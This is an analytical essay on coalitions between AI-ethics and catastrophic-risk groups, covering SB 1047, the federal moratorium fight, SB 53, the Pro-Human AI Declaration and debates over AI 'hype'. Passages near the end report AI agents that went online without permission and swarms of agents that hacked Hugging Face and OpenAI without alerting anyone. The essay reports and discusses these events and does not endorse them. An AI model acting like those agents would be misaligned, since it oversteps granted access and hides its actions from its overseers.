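Researchers in the ethics camp were less enthusiastic. KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* quotes Alex Hanna of the DAIR Institute, who thought the legislature had focused too much on existential risk and too little on specific forms of discrimination. She would have preferred a ban on facial recognition in criminal investigations. She objected more to the legislature's priorities than to the bill's provisions. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which campaigns on technology's effects on workers and tenants, called the bill's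 passage important progress but still saw "gaping holes" in California's rules.

Gordon's organisation had lobbied for AB 2930, a bill that would have made developers assess their systems for discrimination and fined users of discriminatory AI $25,000 per violation. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, withdrew it that summer after a Senate committee limited it to employment. KQED reports that nearly 100 companies outside the technology industry also opposed AB 2930, including an insurer and a dating app. They had little reason to care about SB 1047, so the fact that the bill on catastrophe passed while the one on discrimination died doesn't clearly support the distraction charge. Bauer-Kahan evidently didn't think she had to choose between the two bills, since she also chaired the committee behind the June analysis, which called SB 1047's requirements the "bare minimum" Californians should expect.

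Opponents of SB 1047 also used the distraction charge. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote in a letter that the bill addressed hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, quotes the letter in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*. He agreed that the bill was too narrow but wanted Newsom to sign it anyway. The Nation (2024) compared Lofgren's argument to rejecting a wildfire bill because it does nothing about floods, and noted that California had introduced over 50 AI bills that year, many of them on the risks she listed.

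Lofgren also worried about the bill's effect on open-source software, whose code anyone can inspect and adapt, as did many academics. CalChamber (2024), the newsletter of California's main business lobby, quoted researchers and students at the University of California and elsewhere who called the bill's benefits "questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical". Andrew Ng, an early critic of worry about superintelligence, celebrated the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* reports that a representative of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, wanted the state to address AI's harms as they arose. Disliking talk of extinction is not enough to place such critics in the ethics camp.

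Other critics thought the bill had become too weak. In August, Wiener removed the new state agency that would have enforced it. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*, he also agreed, at Anthropic's request, that the attorney general could sue only when a critical harm was imminent or had already happened. Eleveld and Jaisimha, who run the Transparency Coalition, which works mainly on training data, had admired the original bill. In *California SB 1047* (2024), they compared the limit on lawsuits to holding an oil company responsible for negligent drilling only after a spill. They feared that legislators would pass the weaker version and think they had dealt with AI.

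Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), he objected that it applied strict standards to the largest systems even when they performed basic functions, and took no account of whether a system made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Many in the ethics camp also want regulation to depend on how a system is used. Newsom may have been sincere, but Google, Meta and OpenAI had lobbied hard against the bill, and its supporters blamed them for the veto.

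Those supporters described the veto in similar terms. Speaking for the Future of Life Institute in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, Aguirre (2024) wanted new laws "to hold Big Tech to their commitments". Nunes, in *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women*, accused Newsom of siding with unregulated Big Tech. Accountable Tech's *Statement on Gov. Newsom's Veto of California's Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2024) called the veto a giveaway to Big Tech and listed threats to civil rights and the environment alongside "other catastrophic harms". The group, which campaigns against the power of technology companies, had collected more than 7,300 signatures for SB 1047.

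### The fight over a federal moratorium

In May 2025, Republicans on a House of Representatives committee added a clause to the federal budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. This threatened laws that each camp cared about. The Leadership Conference's *Letter With 50+ Signatures to U.S. Senate*, signed by civil rights groups, pointed out that the clause would block enforcement of the Colorado AI Act, which addresses discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The clause would also have blocked enforcement of a successor to SB 1047.

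About 140 organisations signed NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter to Congress published by the National Consumer Law Center. DAIR, Data & Society, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Mozilla signed, as did Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also lobby for laws on catastrophic risk. Most of the letter was about discrimination, sexualised chatbot conversations with children, deepfakes and biased decisions about healthcare. One sentence mentioned cyberattacks on infrastructure and the production of biological weapons. The signatories admitted that they would "undoubtedly disagree" about other parts of the budget bill.

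Several overlapping campaigns against the moratorium followed. Axios' *Civil rights groups urge Congress to oppose AI moratorium* (2025) lists the NAACP and Color Of Change among the signatories of The Leadership Conference's letter. *Bipartisan lawmakers from 50 states tell Congress* describes a letter from state legislators that Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Transparency Coalition and two groups concerned with children and media helped organise. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to billions of dollars for broadband, and Demand Progress' *Senate AI Moratorium Worse than House Version* reports that more than 140 groups opposed that version. By the eve of the vote, the Future of Life Institute and Data & Society were both asking senators to oppose the moratorium.

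These groups opposed the moratorium for different reasons. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes Encode on deepfake pornography and scams against the elderly, and the Teamsters union on harm to workers. The committee's sequel, *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, includes the conservative Heritage Foundation, which wanted to protect the constitutional role of state legislatures.

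On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Governors, attorneys general and many Republicans had also objected to it, so the vote doesn't mean that either camp had persuaded 99 senators. When supporters of a moratorium tried to attach one to a defence bill that autumn, Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) announced another joint letter, with more signatories than before.

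### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a group of researchers to study the most advanced models. Wiener drew on their report for SB 53, which relied more on disclosure than SB 1047 had. The new bill required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it kept the whistleblower protections and CalCompute. California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) again lists Encode and Economic Security California Action as sponsors, with the Secure AI Project replacing the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm.

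In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed TechEquity's advocacy arm among the bill's supporters. By September, the committee was describing a large coalition of civil society, labour and AI safety groups, plus Anthropic. The coalition stayed together although late amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Newsom signed the bill a year after vetoing SB 1047.

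New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, also required developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes. Accountable Tech, which had urged her to sign, is one of the few groups outside the catastrophic-risk camp that campaigned for such a law in both states. But its support is weak evidence of how researchers who study AI's present harms view such laws.

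| Measure | Catastrophic-risk groups | Ethics groups | Labour, women's and consumer groups | Main opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Sponsors and most early supporters | DAIR's Hanna critical; leading institutes absent from the April 2024 lists | SAG-AFTRA, NOW, SEIU and Accountable Tech in favour; Transparency Coalition disappointed by amendments | Google, Meta, OpenAI, business associations, many open-source advocates | Vetoed, September 2024 |
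| Federal moratorium | Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute against | DAIR and Data & Society against | Against, in large numbers | The groups listed here opposed the measure; its backers included Republican leaders and technology companies | Removed from the budget bill, July 2025 |
| SB 53 | Encode and Secure AI Project as sponsors | Positions of the leading institutes not established | TechEquity Action and labour groups in favour | Business associations | Signed, September 2025 |
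| RAISE Act | In favour | Positions of the leading institutes not established | Accountable Tech in favour | Technology companies and investors | Signed with changes, December 2025 |

### Three statements and their signatories

In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a letter asking companies to let staff raise concerns without retaliation. Their list of dangers, as quoted in the California Assembly committee's June analysis, ran from the entrenchment of existing inequalities through misinformation to loss of control and extinction. The group did not ask ethics researchers to co-sign as outsiders, so their absence is not a refusal. Gebru's departure from Google had shown that the ethics camp needs protection from retaliation as much as safety researchers do, and people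 could support that protection without agreeing about which warnings were right.

The People's AI Action Plan came out in July 2025, three weeks after the Senate vote and just before the White House published its own plan. The AI Now Institute helped to organise it, according to the institute's *White House Unveils Sweeping Plan to Win Global AI Race Through Deregulation*. Its announcement lists more than 90 organisations, including DAIR, the Algorithmic Justice League and Data & Society. They wanted AI policy to put workers, public services and clean energy before the interests of technology companies, and they argued that communities should be able to reject some uses of AI.

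Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety were not on the list, and it is unclear from the announcement whether they were invited. But NOW, SEIU, Accountable Tech, TechEquity and Economic Security California, the sister organisation of SB 1047's co-sponsor, had all signed. These groups had worked with both camps and might be able to act as go-betweens, although most aren't policy brokers in the framework's sense because they have strong policy aims of their own.

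In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could proceed safely and "strong public buy-in", as quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. The institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures. According to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the dangers listed in the statement included economic upheaval and threats to civil liberties as well as extinction.

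Unlike the extinction statement of 2023, this one proposed a policy, and its condition about public support partly addressed the ethics camp's complaint that a few technologists were deciding for everyone. Both organisations described the signatories by profession and politics, so their descriptions don't show how many had previously put present harms first. The signatures also don't show who declined, since people who didn't sign may never have been asked.

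Some in the ethics camp might refuse the statement's terms. Torres expected safety researchers to join the race once they thought AI was under control, and the statement would allow them to if the public agreed. People who object to superintelligence only because it is unsafe can accept these terms, but someone who thinks the whole project is wrong would want a permanent ban.

### A shared opponent or closer beliefs

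One explanation for the cooperation is that some people in each camp had come to accept part of what the other believed. Another is that both camps were fighting the same companies and politicians, so an alliance was useful even if nobody had changed their mind. Only the first would mean that the camps had learned from each other about AI's dangers, though in the second case they might still have learned about tactics.

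Most of the evidence on the moratorium favours the second explanation. The signatories expected to disagree about other matters and gave different reasons for opposing the moratorium. The catastrophic-risk groups then did not sign the People's AI Action Plan. Signing it would have meant endorsing the ethics camp's goals, not just rejecting someone else's.

But a shared opponent can't fully explain why the two camps united against the moratorium, because Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047 and the leading ethics institutes still didn't appear among its early supporters. The difference seems to be what each camp stood to lose. The ethics camp would lose little if SB 1047 failed, but a moratorium would have blocked the state laws it had backed, along with everyone else's. Rivals may unite against a common opponent only when it threatens something each of them already has.

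Some evidence does suggest that the two sides' beliefs were converging. Fund Her repeated the argument that guardrails would come too late, and DAIR signed a letter that mentioned biological weapons. A second report in The Verge described SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047 as becoming more than "a marriage of convenience". But these examples are weak. The women's groups and the actors' union had no known record of dismissing catastrophic risk, so they may have been forming a first opinion. DAIR signed a long letter with 140 other organisations, so it may have accepted a sentence that it would not have written itself.

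Campaigners also choose the reasons in their letters to suit their readers. After the SB 1047 veto, an Encode official warned of biological weapons and a failing power grid, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Nine months later, the letter to senators that Encode led against the moratorium cited eating disorders, self-harm and scams. Encode began as a campaign against algorithmic bias, so it may well have believed both messages throughout.

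Joint signatures can't settle whether the two camps' beliefs have moved closer or they are only useful allies, because groups would probably sign in either case. Suppose an ethics group would sign a letter against the moratorium with a probability of 0.9 if its beliefs had moved closer to the other camp's, and 0.8 if it only saw a useful ally. Its signature would multiply the odds in favour of closer beliefs by 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. Now suppose it spent its own money campaigning for tests of biological risk when no company objected to them. If the probabilities of that were 0.3 and 0.03, the odds would rise tenfold. The numbers are invented, but they show why spending money on the other camp's cause without a common opponent would be much better evidence.

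A catastrophic-risk group could pass the same test by putting serious effort into a bill like AB 2930. Researchers could also interview the same officials before and after a campaign, asking separately how serious they think each danger is and how useful they find the alliance. It would support the shared-opponent explanation if officials came to value the alliance more but still ranked the dangers the same way. A third test is whether the groups keep cooperating on a topic that divides technology companies. SB 53 comes closest, because Anthropic supported it and labour groups did not leave, but enough of the industry opposed it that the groups still had a common opponent.

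### Rating 2024 and 2025

These ratings cover both the campaigns and the academic dispute, including Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper on eugenics and the replies to it.

| Indicator | Ethics camp | Catastrophic-risk camp |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between positions | Moderate: agreement on protecting state laws, different priorities for new ones | Moderate: the same |
| Perceived threat | Moderate: concern that bills on catastrophe took attention from discrimination | Low: companies, not ethics researchers, were the main danger to its bills |
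| Unwillingness to compromise | Moderate: joint letters against the moratorium, separate plans for what should replace it | Low: pricing rules, CalCompute and whistleblower protections to suit a wider coalition |
| Bad motives imputed | Moderate: little in the campaigns, but continued accusations about eugenics and longtermism | Low: accusations of bad faith aimed mostly at companies |
| Substantive engagement | Low: campaigners listed the other side's concerns without discussing its evidence | Moderate: detailed replies on distraction and eugenics, little use of research on present harms |
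| **Overall** | **Moderate** | **Low** |

The ethics camp's rating for motives averages two very different settings. The accusations in Gebru and Torres's paper would rate high by themselves, while the letters against the moratorium contain no such accusations. The camp's overall rating would be moderate whichever of the two was used. DAIR, which Gebru runs, signed one of those letters alongside Encode a year after the paper came out, so deep distrust of the other camp didn't stop at least one organisation from forming a limited alliance.

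## Wider coalitions and the charge of hype, 2026

In 2024 and 2025, groups from the two camps cooperated on particular bills, usually for a few months at a time. The Future of Life Institute attempted something more lasting in January 2026, when it brought about 90 people to a hotel in New Orleans to agree on principles for AI. It kept the guest list secret, so nobody knew who else was coming until they arrived. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026) opens with a report by The Verge that church leaders and conservative academics sat next to union representatives.

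The institute deliberately left out AI companies, although technology executives had attended its 2017 conference on beneficial AI. Emilia Javorsky, who runs the institute's futures programme, said that corporate influence had dominated earlier discussions, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*. Campaigners had made a similar complaint about the Bletchley summit in 2023.

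The attendee biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) show a wide range of backgrounds. Attendees from the catastrophic-risk camp included the heads of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI US, and Connor Leahy, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI. Several others came from organisations that work on existing harms. Marc Rotenberg founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a network of policy experts and human rights advocates. Calli Schroeder, of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, studies how current systems affect people's lives. Ranya Ahmed oversees work on algorithmic justice at the American Civil Liberties Union. The attendees also included pastors, a rabbi, researchers from the Heritage Foundation and a mother whose son had died attempting a social media challenge.

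### What the signatories agreed to

The institute released *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on 4 March. Hardin (2026) writes in the announcement, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, that the coalition drafted the declaration at several workshops and finalised it after the New Orleans meeting. The institute alone wrote the preamble, and signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, not necessarily with every line.

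There are 33 principles under five headings:

- Keeping humans in charge. The declaration repeats the conditional ban on superintelligence from the institute's 2025 statement. Powerful systems need an off-switch, and nobody should design them to copy themselves or resist shutdown.
- Avoiding concentration of power. There should be no AI monopolies or bailouts, and decisions about how AI transforms work need democratic support.
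- Protecting the human experience. Companies should test chatbots for effects such as suicidal thoughts before release, and should not exploit children's emotional attachment.
- Human agency and liberty. People should control their personal data, and AI systems should not become legal persons.
- Responsibility and accountability. Developers should be liable for defects, and executives should face criminal penalties if their systems cause catastrophic harm.

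Neither "extinction" nor "discrimination" appears in the declaration. Leaving out "extinction" did the catastrophic-risk camp little harm, because most of its usual demands are under the first heading. The ethics camp did less well. It could welcome the principles on monopolies, privacy and liability, but none of the 33 principles deals directly with biased hiring or policing, the people who label training data, or the environmental impact of data centres.

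The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American union federation, supported the declaration but published a supplementary statement with it on what the text lacked. The institute asked for stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and civil rights at work, and warned of "discriminatory and anti-worker outcomes". It also objected to treating the adoption of AI as inevitable.

The preamble accuses "an influential fringe" of wanting to alter or replace humanity. Gebru and Torres had attacked transhumanism in AI on similar grounds, though they also blamed longtermists. The similarity does not show that the institute learned from them, because religious conservatives have their own objections to transhumanism. One signatory, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, used the word in the announcement to condemn Silicon Valley and the federal government.

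The list of supporters has grown to more than 900 people and 313 organisations. Hardin names the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Public Citizen among the first organisations. Individual supporters include Yoshua Bengio, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has also signed, despite the decision to keep companies out of the meeting.

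### The missing institutes

Neither the New Orleans biographies nor Hardin's announcement mentions the AI Now Institute, the DAIR Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League or Data & Society, though the announcement names only some of the supporters. Neither the announcement nor Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* includes an explanation from these groups. The guest list was secret, so it is unclear whether they declined invitations or never received any.

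They had plausible reasons to stay away. The year before, all four had backed the People's AI Action Plan, which was closer to their priorities. Some of their researchers doubt that superintelligence is a meaningful goal, so a principle about when to allow it might seem to concede too much. An organisation that campaigns against racist technology could well refuse to share a platform with Bannon. If so, the institute's success in recruiting conservatives made the declaration less attractive to the camp it had quarrelled with in 2023.

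One signatory does come from the centre of that quarrel. Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and now runs the foundation behind the Signal messaging app, had dismissed existential risk as a ghost story. Much of the declaration would appeal to someone who cares about privacy and corporate power, and she could agree with its spirit without changing her mind about extinction. But she agreed to sign alongside people whose central fear she had ridiculed, which suggests that her distrust of them had limits.

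Another attendee, Colin McGlynn, openly argued for reconciliation. He works for Demand Progress, which had helped organise opposition to the federal moratorium on state AI laws. In his biography he writes that everyone worried about AI, for whatever reason, is on the same side, and that the tensions between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" are "counterproductive for both sides".

### A broad movement or a narrow one

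A month after the leaders' meeting in New Orleans, ordinary campaigners tried a similar alliance in London. PauseAI organised a march with Pull the Plug, a new group that wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how AI develops. One of its founders also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion.

About 300 people came at the peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the previous summer. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes illustrators angry about the use of their work, marchers worried about data centres' water use, and an academic who had won a class action against Apple and spoke almost entirely about corporate power. PauseAI's leaders spoke about extinction. The day ended with an assembly where people discussed their fears in small groups and the organisers welcomed disagreement. This gave people a chance to learn from each other,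 although it was not the kind of professional forum Weible and Nohrstedt have in mind.

Some people in the catastrophic-risk camp worry about such breadth. As Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* explains, they have feared that other concerns would take attention from extinction and perhaps push it out of legislation. This is the distraction charge in reverse, since each camp has assumed that political attention is fixed and suspected that the other would use it up.

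Polling gives the fear some support. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, in which the public ranked existential risk lowest among its potential concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships. A movement that followed public opinion would therefore spend little time on extinction. The Future of Life Institute's own poll looks more encouraging, with 69% of 1,004 likely voters wanting to prohibit superintelligence until it is proven safe, but people can support a measure without making it a priority.

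Those who argue for a broader coalition start from how little the narrow movement had achieved in public. A March protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, some with signs that few passers-by would have understood. Researchers had long preferred private conversations with executives and officials, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. That fear had some basis, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. But in a survey of 17 prominent safety experts about the field's mistakes, the main complaints included that it was too insular and its arguments too theoretical.

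Supporters of a broader movement also think the concerns are connected. Someone who worries about losing a job to AI may come to worry about gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence over society as they hand over more of its work to machines. Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that people talk about economic problems because they feel them now, and that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

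On 10 April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly written about existential risk and posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer suggests the attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn anger into political action. One crime can't establish that, and members of large movements sometimes turn to violence too.

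A coalition can also be so broad that its members make incompatible demands. At the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in September, Bannon appeared with Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator. Both wanted tighter control of AI companies, but according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, Sanders called for an immediate pause and a treaty with China, while Bannon wanted to slow development and cut China off from American AI technology.

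### Campaigns in the states and lobbying in Washington

The declaration does not address whether Congress should override state AI laws, even though opposition to a moratorium on those laws had done more than anything else to unite the camps in 2025. Its principle that AI companies should not be exempt from oversight is compatible with state regulation or with a strict federal law that replaces it. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute's statement appeals to federal, state and local leaders, whereas Bannon wants a national regulatory organisation. Leaving the question open presumably made it easier to recruit conservatives, but it also meant that no one could infer a signatory's position on pre-emption from their signature.

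In February the Future of Life Institute began a campaign for state and federal AI rules, with up to $8 million for advertising in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. In March Governor Ron DeSantis directed Florida's agencies to work with the institute on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companions, which are chatbots that people use as friends or partners.

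The Florida project is some evidence that a catastrophic-risk organisation will work on a present harm itself, which takes more effort than signing a letter. It comes close to testing whether the institute shares beliefs with AI ethics advocates or only finds the alliance useful. But the institute had a strategic reason to help, because child safety is popular with politicians it wants on its side, and the companies that make AI companions are opponents in its wider campaign. Work on biased hiring or welfare software would be stronger evidence of shared beliefs, because it would win the institute fewer new allies on the right.

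The opposition had much more money. Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, founded Leading the Future, a political fund that supports industry-friendly candidates and campaigns against those who want regulation. It claims to have raised $140 million for the 2026 elections, although in April Transformer put its reported fundraising at just over $75 million.

Companies were also lobbying directly. Common Dreams' *Big AI is Blitzing Washington*, an opinion article from the summer, reports that Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of the year and OpenAI spent $2.22 million. Altman was meeting legislators and officials while the White House finalised an executive order on AI, only days after OpenAI's agents had attacked another company. The article is mainly about corporate power, but it also draws on the kind of incident safety researchers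 had warned about, so someone from either camp could have written it.

This spending gave the camps a common opponent again. It does not show how their organisations divided over individual state bills.

### Coxon's resignation

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, went online without permission and did things nobody had approved. In the most serious incident, according to Texas Public Radio, swarms of OpenAI's agents worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face and OpenAI itself without alerting anyone.

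On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had previously worked, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." According to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*, his message had over 100 million views in a day. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. The next day, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC this was "not unreasonable".

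Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other AI executives then called for a slowdown. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was among those who resisted. People who already distrusted the companies found it odd that firms racing to build a technology were asking everyone to slow down. Coxon had anticipated the charge of hype, but the executives' call made it more popular.

In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), the science writer Philip Ball develops the critics' case. He points out that Coxon was a junior researcher and that his warning was not new. Ball was dismayed that journalists mostly assumed the people making AI must know best. In his view, the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and presenting technical progress as almost a law of nature. He cites the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote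 *Stochastic Parrots* and lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle".

### Three versions of the hype charge

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander separates three motives that commentators had attributed to the companies: advertising their products, distracting people from present harms, and getting regulators to shut out smaller competitors. Alexander, who had called for an alliance between the camps in 2022, thinks all three explanations are clearly false.

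He first argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. He also lists people who gave up money to speak freely, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked about $2 million by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise it.

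His second argument is that Amodei held these fears too early to have invented them to sell Claude. Amodei had no job in technology, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, when he was discussing the danger of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky in October 2013. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he said publicly that he feared an arms race and hoped the companies would cooperate. Alexander's third argument is that such plots would be extremely stupid, since companies would be asking for restrictions on their own business.

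#### Advertising

The advertising version of the charge is that warnings of extinction help sell AI to businesses by making it sound powerful. If this means that executives made up the danger, Alexander's dates are a strong reply. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, adds that companies discourage current employees from discussing extinction, mainly through cultural pressure, and that the most worried employees often resign so that they can talk. A company that wanted to use the danger as advertising would encourage its employees to discuss it.

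Ball's best answer holds even if the warnings are sincere. He thinks technology companies have spread the myth of their own genius so successfully that they now seem to believe it. Their warnings can still be flattering, because an executive who says his product might take over the world is also saying that it is extraordinarily powerful. Ball also has a reasonable reply to the survey, which is that knowing how to build models doesn't make someone an expert on how societies collapse or recover.

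Alexander's own evidence shows that sincere and commercial motives can coexist in one company. In 2017 Amodei hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley proposed that laboratories form a coalition to avoid an arms race. He recalled that Brockman kept asking how this would help the company to raise money and win. If a company employs people with each motive, showing that some of them are sincere doesn't explain why the company publicises some warnings and not others. Alexander explains convincingly where the fears came from, but is less convincing about how companies have used them since.

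#### Distraction

Alexander describes this version as a calculation that newspaper space given to extinction can't go to plagiarism or water use. He is probably right that no company planned this, but many ethics researchers have never claimed that one did. They argue that warnings about extinction draw attention away from present harms, which even honest warnings could do. Experiments on readers have found little sign of this effect, although nobody has measured it in legislatures.

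Attention to AI rose quickly in the autumn of 2026. Mowshowitz quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd out of 39 issues. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had arranged to meet one member of Congress and ended up with about six in the room, asking basic questions. Critics of the distraction charge would expect this growth in total attention, but these examples don't show whether present harms received more or less attention as a result.

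#### Regulatory capture

According to Alexander, the most popular version of the hype charge is that companies exaggerate the danger so that governments will trust only a few large, well-connected firms to develop AI. Much of what the industry has done is evidence against this. OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, and OpenAI's president helped to found a political fund that campaigns against regulation. Obsolete reports that the journalist Taylor Lorenz and the watchdog director Tyler Johnston linked that fund's sister organisation to two accounts on X, one called "Doomers are dumb" and another that posed as a violent opponent of AI. If they are right, people close to the industry were trying to make the warnings look deranged, which would make regulators less likely to believe them.

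However, a company can take a danger seriously and still try to shape the rules in its own favour. Anthropic warned of catastrophe in 2024 and also obtained weaker enforcement provisions in SB 1047. Altman's meetings in Washington after the attack on Hugging Face could reflect real concern, self-interest or both. The charge of hype is therefore strongest as a prediction about the effects of regulation. Researchers could check whether rules that follow the warnings put heavier duties on the largest developers or mainly create costs that only those developers can afford.

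The camps are also closest on this version. One principle of the declaration is that AI companies must not have undue influence over the rules that govern them. The catastrophic-risk organisations that support the declaration evidently think regulatory capture matters even when extinction is also a danger.

### Sincere but mistaken

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, reject both the warnings of extinction and the theory that these warnings are a trick. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they write that people have overlooked the possibility that the warnings are sincere but wrong, and counterproductive for safety. They joke that everyone else seems to think the alarmists are geniuses and disagrees only about whether they are benevolent or evil.

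The newsletter shares its name with an essay they published in 2025. They call AI "normal" but expect it to matter about as much as the industrial revolution. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, replied with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply lists claims in the essay that it disputes, including that advanced AI will spread slowly through society, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people can control AI systems well enough without first giving them the right goals.

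These claims explain why they think the warnings do harm. If AI is a normal technology, society has time to adapt, and the best general protection is resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of shock. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical review, summarises their view that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be normal. The argument is much weaker for someone who thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few years, because society would then have little time to become resilient.

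Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments badly underinvest in protection against catastrophic risk, and they credit effective altruists for saying so. Their main example is a 2019 report which warned that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5% of the world economy. Adequate preparation would have cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year.

A rough calculation shows why they find this kind of reasoning persuasive. For 7.7 billion people, preparation would have cost about $8–15 billion a year. World output in 2019 was around $88 trillion, so a 5% loss would be about $4.4 trillion. Preparation would pay for itself if it reduced the annual probability of such a pandemic by

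$8–15 billion ÷ $4.4 trillion ≈ 0.2–0.3 percentage points,

even before counting a single death. Unlike the longtermist sum about 10¹⁶ future people, this one uses a danger with many precedents and a loss that people alive today would suffer. Narayanan and Kapoor accept expected-value reasoning for pandemics, but not when longtermists extend it to the far future or to extinction from AI.

They think cybersecurity is in an even worse state because its specialists rarely model catastrophic failures. They consider Amodei's suggestion that swarms of agents might take over the entire internet somewhat exaggerated but worth studying. They also worry about gradual damage, such as news sites losing readers and income when chatbots answer questions that used to send people to them. They see AI as worsening existing weaknesses in all these cases, so they would strengthen the threatened institutions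 rather than rely mainly on improving the models' behaviour.

Their evidence that the warnings are counterproductive is weaker. They point out that Coxon's prediction received far more attention than the summer's hacks, which had actually happened. But they acknowledge that the hacks had caused no known harm to ordinary people, and the hacks might have attracted little attention even without the prediction. The history of pandemics is also ambiguous. At least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since 2009, and governments ignored most of them. That could mean that warnings don't produce good policy, or that these were too polite. Narayanan and Kapoor find it hard not to sympathise with people who want stronger language.

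Their exchange with the catastrophic-risk camp is still one of the best examples of moderate conflict in 2026. They accept some of the other side's evidence, say exactly which conclusions they reject, and do not accuse anyone of lying. After its members had debated both men, the AI Futures Project answered their claims one by one and thanked them for their effort.

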